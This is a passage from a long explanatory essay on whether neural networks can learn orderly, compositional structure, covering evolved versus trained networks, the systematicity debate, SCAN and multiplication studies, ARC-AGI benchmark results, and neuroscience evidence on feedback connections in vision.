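They also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways. The results were similar for two other pictures and for networks that used only ReLUs. Looking at combinations of units didn't reveal a hidden order either.

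Kumar and colleagues suspect that aiming directly at a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. One reason is that in the ancestry of the evolved skull, symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull, so later pictures could build on it. Another is that an earlier experiment, which used the same evolutionary method but aimed directly at a chosen picture, produced networks with more units and connections than the Picbreeder originals.

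### From one picture to a large model

The comparison favours the evolved network in several ways. The target picture came from that network, so a tidy solution was certain to exist, and people had chosen its ancestors partly for how their pictures looked. The trained network learned from every pixel, so there were no unseen inputs on which its disorder could cause a mistake. Its training rewarded only the right colours, not symmetry inside the network.

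Kumar and colleagues reply that the whole picture corresponds to everything a large model can do, not to one of its answers. On this view, disorder would hurt the model's performance later, when it had to learn something new or handle a subject that its training data barely covered. This is plausible, but one picture can't show how common the problem is in a model trained on trillions of words.

Their evidence from large models consists mostly of odd mistakes. GPT-3 correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but in three out of three tries it said that three chickens, two ducks and four geese made ten animals. GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. These mistakes suggest that the models had learned separate procedures for cases that should share one.

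GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove its internal organisation improved, because more training could have just added more special cases. They are right, but if mistakes count as evidence of fracture and their disappearance doesn't count against it, the hypothesis is hard to test from behaviour, and researchers have to look inside the model.

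Researchers who have looked inside large models have found both kinds of organisation. Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that language models often do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes other studies that found orderly internal structures for days of the week, colours and counting. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who worked on both that paper and the skull study, suggest that models may organise well-covered topics neatly and the rest in a fractured way.

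The philosopher of science David Freeborn (2026) similarly argues in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* that fragmentation is the default, because a network can fit its data in many ways and there is little pressure to unify them once its predictions are good enough. Unification can still happen, but usually only when something strongly favours simpler solutions.

### Training tidier networks

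In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a separate group tested whether the evolved network's wiring made it orderly. They kept the sparse wiring, randomized the other weights, and trained the network by gradient descent. Many of its units became symmetrical, though the network was less orderly than the original.

They then tried to find suitable wiring without evolution. Their method removes units that closely duplicate others in the same layer, retrains the network, and repeats. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and left much clearer patterns. To score the results, they changed each remaining weight slightly and used an image-recognition model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. The choice of which connections to keep mattered more than how many were kept. With the same number of weights left,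 three standard ways of removing weights scored zero, while the new method always scored above zero.

Scores also depended on the number of layers, and the best number was different for each picture. When Do and colleagues trained one network to draw three pictures, the tidy units disappeared. That is discouraging for a general system, which has to do far more than three things. But the three pictures were unrelated, so a network would gain little from sharing anything between them.

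Sheppard and colleagues left the wiring alone and changed what training rewards. They added a small second network, called a unified factored organizer, that tries to compress the main network's activity into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Training minimises

error on the task + λ × error of the reconstruction

where λ sets how much the second part counts. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this favours orderly units. On a Picbreeder butterfly, gradient descent then produced more symmetrical units than usual, though not on every run, and it drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

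To find out whether tidiness helps with anything besides appearance, they trained small transformers on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with only 97 numbers. There are 9,312 such problems, and the transformers trained on half of them. On this kind of task, a network typically memorises the training problems early and only much later begins to solve the others, a delayed improvement called grokking. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, is a common way to speed it up. The table shows how many steps the transformers took to get 99% of the unseen problems right, using the fastest version of the organizer:

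| Training method | Median number of steps | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Organizer | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |
| Weight decay | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and organizer | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |

These are large improvements, even though each step takes more computation with the organizer. But it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from learning what orderly activity looks like. In another version, a trained organizer reduced the number of steps from 98,000 to 13,000, while an organizer that kept its random starting weights still reduced it to 33,000. Part of the benefit seems to come from just forcing activity through a narrow channel.

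The first row of the table also supports the defenders of ordinary training. With no special help, gradient descent found a general solution in all eight runs, more than a million steps after a typical network would have memorised its examples. Someone who stopped training at 100,000 steps would have wrongly concluded that gradient descent couldn't find one.

Nobody knows whether the organizer would help a large language model. Sheppard and colleagues have tried it only on small networks, and the current version needs fixed-length inputs in which each position always has the same role, unlike ordinary text.

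## Can these networks combine familiar parts in new ways?

Someone who can add up pencils and pens can also add up chickens and ducks, but GPT-3 apparently had to learn addition again for the new objects. Critics predicted this sort of failure long before language models existed. They blamed the networks' lack of symbols, parts that stay the same wherever they appear.

### John loves Mary

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published the classic version of the argument in 1988. It goes roughly like this:

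1. Anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, and considered it a law of human thought and not a coincidence.
2. If thoughts consist of separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, the law is easy to explain, because the same parts and the same rule for combining them produce both thoughts.
3. In a network, one unit might stand for "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John". Nothing ties the two units together, so a network could easily have one and lack the other.
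4. Engineers could design a network that does contain symbols and rules. But then the symbols would explain the systematicity, and the network would just be the hardware they run on.

This argument is about why people are systematic, so a network that happened to handle both sentences wouldn't answer it. But symbols don't guarantee systematicity either, as the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out. A programmer can easily write a grammar that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Whether the mind uses symbols or a network, something else, such as evolution or learning, has to explain why people are systematic. Experiments can show whether training makes networks systematic too.

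Gary Marcus made the complaint more precise by asking how a network could represent a variable. The simplest example is the identity function, f(x) = x. Someone who understands it can apply it to any input, because x can stand for anything. The network that learned to copy even binary numbers, but got the last digit of odd ones wrong, had not learned such a rule.

Infants seem to do better. In a 1999 study by Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to made-up sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga". They could then tell "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe", although all the syllables were new.

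Attention gives a transformer something close to a variable. The weights that copy a token's numbers from one position to another work the same way for every token, so the variable can stand for any token the network has learned to represent. A transformer can therefore avoid Marcus's problem with the last digit if training finds the right weights.

### How a list of numbers can have parts

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn that a network can represent structure without giving each symbol its own unit. Smolensky's method, the tensor product, uses one list of numbers for each person and another for each role. Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the role of lover is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of beloved is (0.8, −0.6). To put John in the role of lover, the network multiplies each of John's numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives a small table.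 It does the same for Mary as the beloved and adds the two tables. With a semicolon between rows, "John loves Mary" becomes

(0.6, 0.8; 1.2, 1.6) + (2.4, −1.8; 0.8, −0.6) = (3, −1; 2, 1)

"Mary loves John" is represented as (2.6, 1.8; 2.2, −0.4) and "John loves Mary" as (3, −1; 2, 1), so the network can tell the two sentences apart. To identify the lover, it multiplies the numbers in each row by the matching numbers in the lover role, (0.6, 0.8), and adds the products. For "John loves Mary", 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which gives (1, 2), the vector for John. The same calculation works for any person in that role, including one absent from the network's training, so the role behaves like a variable.

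This requires many more numbers for nested sentences such as "Bill knows that John loves Mary". With 100 numbers per person and ten roles, a simple sentence takes 1,000 numbers, and each level of nesting multiplies that by ten.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that John's numbers can be recovered from the table but aren't really present in it, so they can't cause anything. This objection is weak, because a single layer of weights can recover the numbers and pass them on. Their stronger objection was that Smolensky had shown that a network can be systematic, but not why it would have to be.

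### Learning to jump twice

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned the argument into a test called SCAN. A network has to translate commands into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. There are 20,910 commands, and the difficulty depends on which ones Lake and Baroni left out of training. These are the best results they got for each version:

| Commands in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
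| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Combinations that include "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations that include "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

The last row is almost a pure case of what Fodor and Pylyshyn described. The networks had learned "jump", "walk twice" and "run twice", but they couldn't work out "jump twice". They did much better with "turn left" because many of the other training commands also involved turning left.

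These were recurrent networks, so a lack of loops can't explain the failure. A year later, Roberto Dessì and Baroni got about 69% accuracy on the "jump" version with a convolutional network, which has no loops.

By 2022, researchers at Google had gotten a language model to score at least 99% on every version of SCAN with only 14 worked examples. They prompted the model to break each command into shorter ones and translate those in order. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting reached only 16%. The model had an advantage over Lake and Baroni's networks because it had already learned what "jump" and "twice" mean in English, and the researchers had chosen how to break up the commands.

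Lake and Baroni published their own answer in 2023. They trained an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights on exercises that each used a different made-up grammar. Each exercise gave a few examples, followed by new commands to translate. In one grammar "dax" might mean a red dot and "fep" might mean "three times", while in the next both words meant something else. Because memorising the meanings didn't help, the network had to learn to infer them from the examples and recombine them.

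After training on about 100,000 grammars, the network got 82% of commands right in a grammar it hadn't seen, compared with 81% for 25 people who took the same test. It also made some of the same mistakes as the people, such as matching every word to exactly one dot. A version trained for SCAN solved more than 99% of the "jump" combinations. But it failed completely on longer action sequences, and on types of sentence structure that its training hadn't covered.

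In this experiment, networks become systematic because training rewards systematic answers and penalises all others, which is the explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn said was missing. A critic can reply that Lake and Baroni put the systematicity into the data by generating every practice grammar from tidy rules. That is true, but people also grow up surrounded by a systematic language. The networks' failure on longer sequences is a more serious problem.

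### Long multiplication

Multiplication is a good test of recombination because multiplying long numbers takes the same few operations as multiplying short ones, repeated more times. In "Faith and Fate" (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but pairs of four-digit numbers 4% of the time. When they trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products, it became nearly perfect at the sizes it had trained on but got almost everything wrong at larger sizes. They concluded from the errors that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen and had not learned the general method.

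A much smaller network did better a year later. Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber first trained the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, to write out each step of a multiplication, then gradually removed the steps during training. It learned to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy while writing only the answer. So 12 layers are enough for the calculation, and GPT-4's failure is better explained by how it had learned arithmetic than by its design. However, this network was trained on nine-digit numbers, so the result doesn't show that it could extend the method to longer ones.

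### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers at Apple reported a similar collapse in June 2025, this time in models that write out long chains of thought. "The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs.

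On small puzzles, models that answered without written reasoning did at least as well as reasoning models. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size both kinds failed every time. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

A model's success rate on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse as discs are added, even if the model remains equally good at each move. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so a model that gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, completes it with probability p^(2^n − 1). With p = 99.93%, it would solve about 92% of seven-disc towers, half of ten-disc towers and 6% of twelve-disc towers.

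Within days, Alex Lawsen published a comment that described problems with the tests. The model had to print every move, and for the tallest towers the list was too long for the space allowed. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models wrote correct ones for 15 discs. In another puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. Some versions had no solution, but Apple had marked models as wrong for not solving them. Lawsen later described the comment as a joke that had got out of hand, and it contained mistakes, but the point about the unsolvable puzzles was correct.

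A Spanish group then repeated the tests without these faults. Models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs, as long as a solution existed. They still had trouble with towers of about eight discs, even when allowed to solve them in stages, so lack of space explained only part of the failure.

In November 2025, another group had a language model solve a 20-disc tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. For every move, a surrounding program called the model afresh, gave it only the current position and the method, and took a vote among several answers. This is good evidence that the model could apply a familiar step in unfamiliar positions, though the program kept track of the million steps.

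### Longer or deeper

Small networks make it easier to separate the effects of a network's design from those of its training. In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, Wei (2026) trained networks to decide whether strings such as "id + id * id" are legal arithmetic expressions, where "id" stands for any number. The training strings had at most 12 tokens, and few had brackets inside brackets.

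A two-layer transformer with 165,953 weights was still perfect on strings of 1,000 tokens, but it rejected the five-token string "((id))". Wei then trained another copy with more nested examples, two to four levels deep. This copy handled seven levels of brackets, but its accuracy on long strings without nesting fell to between 75% and 82%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Wei found the same trade-off in a different design, a grid whose cells repeatedly update based on their neighbours. It has 18,658 weights and runs until it settles, so it has the loop that the transformer lacks. Both designs could do well on length or depth but not both, so Wei suspects that the training procedure causes the trade-off. The result at 1,000 tokens is less impressive than it sounds, because a string without brackets is legal as long as numbers and operators alternate. A network can check that by comparing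 neighbouring tokens, without tracking nesting.

### Intelligence as learning efficiently

Any single skill can come from practice, which makes it a poor test of recombination. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, built a definition of intelligence around this problem in 2019. Intelligence, for Chollet, is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some technical terms, the measure is

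average over tasks of: difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

A chess program that has played millions of games is very skilled, but it scores low because its skill is divided by that huge amount of experience.

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of small puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and sameness. But Case and Danger stress in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that no two puzzles have the same rule. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, usually combines two or more rules in one puzzle. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, typically in a couple of minutes.

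The language model GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1, and four years later GPT-4o scored only about 5%. In December 2024, a test version of OpenAI's o3, which writes out long chains of thought, reached 87.5% using a very large amount of computing. Ten models now tie at 98.5%, according to the *Results* page of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 scores 95.8%.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of allowed actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people needed on their first try, so a model that finishes through extensive trial and error scores badly. Every leading model scored below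 1% at launch (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%...*).

### From 7.8% to 99.9%

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Two weeks later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record of 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at the start of September.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two testing conditions, and the jump from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 99.9% mixes them. Sol's score comes from the standard condition, in which every company's model plays through the same simple program and carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra's comes from what ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, in which the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the company's own software condenses the history when it gets too long. Under the standard condition, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

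OpenAI had complained about the standard condition before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official program threw away Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The program also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much.

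Chollet largely accepted the complaint. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out software made specially for the test but allowed general settings that any customer can use, if testers report them clearly. ARC Prize now reports both conditions.

| Model | Standard condition | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | not reported |
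| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the foundation's results for the year. The ARC Prize results page doesn't label its scores by condition, but Fable's 97.7% must be an adapter score because its standard score is 81.2%. The companies' scores are nearly the same with the adapter, but Anthropic's model leads under the standard condition.

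It isn't clear why the adapter helps so much. Preserved reasoning probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". Either that setting leaves some reasoning on, or much of the improvement comes from a better record of the game so far.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. About 500 members of the public took part in the testing, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A score of 100% is therefore well above ordinary human performance. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

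### Networks that write symbols

In the fourth step of their argument, Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that a systematic network would turn out to be running a symbol system. Many of the best ARC systems do use symbols, but the network writes them itself. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, then kept the ones that reproduced the puzzle's examples. This method solved about 50% of the public puzzles, while the same model solved fewer than 10% when it answered directly.

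Zeng and colleagues did much the same for ARC-AGI-3. Their software has a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95.4% with the same weights. The gain is somewhat inflated, because they reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, and anyone can study the public games in advance. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* shows how much such help can raise scores. In April, the foundation put as much human knowledge as it could into a program of this kind and scored 95.3% on the public games.

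At the other extreme, Case and Danger built AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples by varying and selecting candidates, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to decide what to try. AlexNot solved 16 of ARC-AGI-2's 120 public puzzles (13.33%) for $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition, and the pair scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

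NVARC alone had won with 24%, so each part probably solves puzzles that the other misses, though the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles. AlexNot shows that some of these puzzles can be solved without a neural network, at a tiny fraction of the usual cost. But it solves only 16 of 120 puzzles, far fewer than networks now can, and Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

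Systems in which a network writes and tests programs have improved much faster. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one built on an open language model with 176 billion weights, compressed to fit on limited hardware. For the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently write programs that transform the grids and test those programs on the examples, and another agent reviews their answers. For the games in ARC-AGI-3, each agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the competition's public leaderboards, without internet access or training on the test games. The winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%, according to Faisal.

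Astra invented its own notation when it played without these tools. ARC Prize found notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which list changes to coloured mechanisms in the order the model planned to make them. In a separate experiment that let Astra run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added modules for combat and for moving guards as they appeared.

Both sides of the old argument can cite this as support. The critics were right that explicit, reusable parts help a great deal with unfamiliar problems. But nobody had to build those parts into the layers, because a network trained on text and code can produce them as needed. Fodor and Pylyshyn's word "hardware" also fits badly, since the network determines which symbols to create and what they mean.

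### What 99.9% settles

This score rules out the strongest version of the complaint, that these networks can only repeat combinations they have already seen. The games in the official test aren't public, each has its own rules, and a model has to discover those rules by playing. Astra did so with fewer actions than most people who finished the same levels.

Counting actions doesn't settle how intelligent Astra is by Chollet's definition, because it measures only experience within a game, and the bottom of Chollet's fraction also includes everything the model learned beforehand. OpenAI hasn't published what Astra trained on, so nobody outside the company knows how many similar games it had already practised. People also bring years of earlier experience to the test, though they have read far less text and code.

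Networks without that background do much worse. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that Vakde trained from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not their answers. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, has since reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that the gap is shrinking. These networks are still much worse at learning from little data than at solving new puzzles after training on most of the internet.

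The scores are also weak evidence about whether the layers need loops. Astra probably repeats some of its layers, and in the games it reads its own notes, which is a loop even if its layers don't repeat. But Vakde's ordinary transformer matched the looped HRM and TRM on ARC-AGI-1. Astra still solved 92% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so it can recombine a good deal before it writes anything.

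ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra generally intelligent, and said when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence. The games are small worlds that have a definite way to win and in which the same action always has the same effect. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just new uses of familiar ones.

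Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed it is a law that certain abilities come in pairs. An average score can't test this, because a model could get 95% and still solve one puzzle while failing another with the same parts in a different order. Testers would have to build such pairs of puzzles and count how often a model solves only one of the two.

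## Does the brain show that feedback connections are needed?

The human brain is the only undisputed example of general intelligence, and it has many feedback connections. Critics of feedforward networks often take this as a sign that intelligence depends on feedback. Most of the evidence comes from vision, where neuroscientists can compare artificial networks with the parts of the brain that do the same job.

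### Wiring in both directions

Felleman and Van Essen (1991), in *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex*, drew on existing anatomical knowledge of the macaque monkey to count 305 pathways among 32 areas of the cortex involved in vision. Of these, 242 formed two-way pairs, in which area A sends fibres to area B and B sends fibres back. For 58 of the other 63, nobody had properly tested the opposite direction, so only five pathways had been tested and found to run one way. The two-way pairs rule out a strictly serial scheme, in which each area passes its results only to the next.

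Felleman and Van Essen could still arrange the areas into ten levels, because forward pathways typically end in the fourth of the cortex's six layers and backward ones avoid it. Signals from the eye first reach an area called V1, and the route for recognising objects then runs through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (Lamme and Roelfsema, 2000) describes a fast sweep up through the areas, after which sideways and backward connections change what the neurons respond to.

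Anatomy can't show how much feedback connections matter for any particular task. A monkey can identify an object in about 200 milliseconds, which leaves little time for signals to travel around loops. So it was reasonable to think that recognition is mostly feedforward and that feedback connections do something slower, such as guiding learning.

### Pictures that take 30 milliseconds longer

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues tried to refute this idea in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical...* (2019) by looking for pictures that monkeys recognize easily but feedforward networks often get wrong. They tested 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object. Two monkeys saw each picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. The monkeys did much better than AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network, on 266 "challenge" pictures, and about as well as AlexNet on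 149 "control" pictures.

The researchers also recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT. For every ten-millisecond window, they trained a linear classifier to identify the object from the neurons' activity, and noted when it became as accurate as the monkeys. This typically happened 115 milliseconds after a control picture appeared and 145 milliseconds after a challenge picture. The neurons started responding to both kinds at the same time, so the signal from the challenge pictures hadn't arrived late. Each stage of this visual pathway takes roughly 10 to 15 milliseconds, so the extra 30 milliseconds leaves time for two or three more stages.

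AlexNet predicted 44% of the explainable variation in IT's early responses but less than 20% in the later ones, which fits the idea that the brain starts with a feedforward sweep and then does something AlexNet can't. However, feedforward networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses better and failed on fewer of the pictures. A recurrent network with only four layers also predicted the late responses better than AlexNet. Kar and colleagues suggest that extra layers and recurrence perform equivalent computations here. The delay is therefore good evidence that the brain takes extra steps on hard pictures, but much weaker evidence that those steps require recurrence.

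Even the first sweep may be more complicated than it sounds. In *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) recorded from V1, V4 and IT at once while two monkeys looked at 1,000 photographs from 100 categories. Activity in V4 at 46 milliseconds helped predict activity in IT at 74 milliseconds, and V4 at 80 milliseconds helped predict IT at 120. The first transfer resembled the early layers of an artificial network, and the second the later, more abstract layers.

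They then tried to identify a photograph's category from IT's activity, where guessing would be right 1% of the time:

| What the decoder received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average activity, linear decoder | 24.6% |
| Average activity, recurrent decoder | 25.4% |
| 20 successive snapshots, recurrent decoder | 42.5% |
| The same snapshots, shuffled in time during training | 30% |

The order of the activity carries information, though the experiment doesn't show that the rest of the brain uses it. Reading that order doesn't require feedback connections either, because a feedforward network could take in all 20 snapshots at once.

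### Switching off the feedback

Recordings can only suggest that feedback causes the late activity. To test this directly, Kar and DiCarlo (2021), in *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, used a drug to silence part of an area near the front of the brain while monkeys identified objects. From about 150 milliseconds on, IT's activity indicated the object less accurately, and the monkeys did worse on the pictures for which this information normally appears late. Both IT activity and the monkeys' choices also became more like those of feedforward networks. This is the strongest evidence that the brain needs feedback for some kinds of recognition, and the pattern of errors is what the earlier experiment would predict.

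Feedback also affects much earlier stages of vision. *Dual parallel stream-specific and generalized effects of corticogeniculate feedback on LGN neurons* (2025) reports experiments that used light to strengthen or weaken the signals that monkeys' visual cortex sends back to the LGN, the relay station between the eye and the cortex. Strengthening these signals made one class of LGN neurons respond to smaller areas and finer detail. This sharpens the incoming signal, but it challenges feedforward models less than the loss of the ability to recognise certain pictures does.

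In people, researchers usually use masking, where a meaningless pattern follows the picture almost immediately. The pattern is supposed to disrupt feedback but leave the first feedforward sweep intact. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) combined masking with two kinds of brain recording. Recurrent activity affected the early visual cortex first and then an area that responds to objects, where it shifted activity towards more complex features. Masking is less precise than a drug because the pattern triggers a new feedforward signal.

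### Which networks behave most like brains?

Another approach is to build networks with and without loops and see which behave more like a brain. In *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019) showed 92 pictures to 15 people and recorded the magnetic fields their brains produced. For each pair of pictures, they measured how much the brain's responses differed at each moment. They then trained networks to reproduce these differences, using other pictures from the same categories.

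An ordinary feedforward network produces one fixed response per layer, so it would obviously fail to match a changing signal. To make the comparison fairer, Kietzmann and colleagues let its units build up their activity over time, and gave it larger filters so that it had about as many weights as the recurrent network. These are the correlations between the networks and the brain in how the average difference between pictures rose and fell:

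| Part of the visual cortex | Feedforward | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Intermediate | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| High-level | 0.47 | 0.97 |

The recurrent network also classified more new pictures correctly, 73.9% compared with about 64%. There were signs of feedback in the recordings too. The distinction between living and non-living things was strongest at about 160 milliseconds in the high-level areas and at about 260 milliseconds in the intermediate areas, as if it had travelled downwards.

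But the two networks had the same number of layers, and one could pass its results through them repeatedly. So the comparison shows that a loop makes better use of a given number of weights. A much deeper feedforward network might have closed some of the gap, as deeper networks did in the monkey experiment.

Later work on behaviour makes that more likely. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) reported that a compact recurrent network led a ranking of how closely models match the brain, and that recurrence was the main reason. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) compared that network and 14 others, some of them recurrent, with 218 people. The task was to classify objects that the researchers had partly covered, cut up, scrambled or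 placed on cluttered backgrounds. Feedback should help most under these conditions.

Larger networks did better, whether or not they had loops, and the conditions that were hard for them were more similar to those that were hard for people. But larger recurrent networks were worse than smaller ones at matching which objects people confused with each other, while feedforward networks showed no such decline. Maniquet and colleagues acknowledge that these loops may be poor copies of the brain's. Still, adding a loop doesn't automatically make a network's vision more like a person's.

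### Unrolling a loop

Deep feedforward networks can stand in for recurrent ones because, as Rumelhart and colleagues pointed out, a loop that runs for a fixed number of steps can be unrolled into layers. This works for feedback between areas too. Suppose a network has two areas, A and B, with connections forward from A to B, backward from B to A, and sideways within each. If x is a still picture, f is the activation function, and a(t) and b(t) are the areas' activities at step t, then

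a(t) = f(Ux + Va(t−1) + Wb(t−1))

b(t) = f(Ya(t) + Zb(t−1))

Here U and Y are the forward weights, V and Z the sideways ones, and W the feedback. Both areas start at zero. Written out for three steps, the calculation is

a(1) = f(Ux), b(1) = f(Ya(1))

a(2) = f(Ux + Va(1) + Wb(1)), b(2) = f(Ya(2) + Zb(1))

a(3) = f(Ux + Va(2) + Wb(2)), b(3) = f(Ya(3) + Zb(2))

Each line in the list uses only results from earlier lines. If each of the six results gets its own layer, the network has no loops and gives the same answer. The feedback from B to A becomes a forward connection from the second layer to the third. Therefore, no experiment on a task that takes a limited time can prove that the task requires a loop.

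Engineers may have been building unrolled loops without intending to. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) cites work by Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio on residual networks, a very deep feedforward design. A residual network is equivalent to a recurrent network if certain layers share the same weights, and making those layers share weights barely reduced the networks' accuracy.

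### What a loop saves

van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept the equivalence but argue that it ignores cost. If the picture and each area in the example have 1,000 numbers, each of the five tables holds a million weights. The recurrent network needs 2,000 units and 5 million connections however long it runs. A physical copy of the unrolled version grows with every step:

| Steps | Units | Connections |
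|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,000 | 12 million |
| 10 | 20,000 | 47 million |
| 100 | 200,000 | 497 million |

A brain has to grow, feed and find room for those connections. It also has to learn their strengths from limited experience or specify them in its genes. Reusing the same tissue would therefore have been an evolutionary advantage, provided the same operation is useful more than once. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that many deep networks can't be compressed by reusing the same units, because their layers perform different operations.

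A loop can also run for longer on harder inputs. One recurrent network stops once its confidence in what a picture shows reaches a set threshold. By changing this threshold, its designers could match the accuracy of three feedforward networks of different sizes, using about the same average amount of computation as each. One network could therefore replace three and use more computation where it was most useful, but it was no more accurate for the same average amount of computation.

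The equivalence no longer holds when the input has no fixed length. Someone watching a street may need to remember a car that disappeared behind a lorry a minute ago. A recurrent network can carry information about the car forward indefinitely, while a feedforward network can use only as much of the past as fits into its input.

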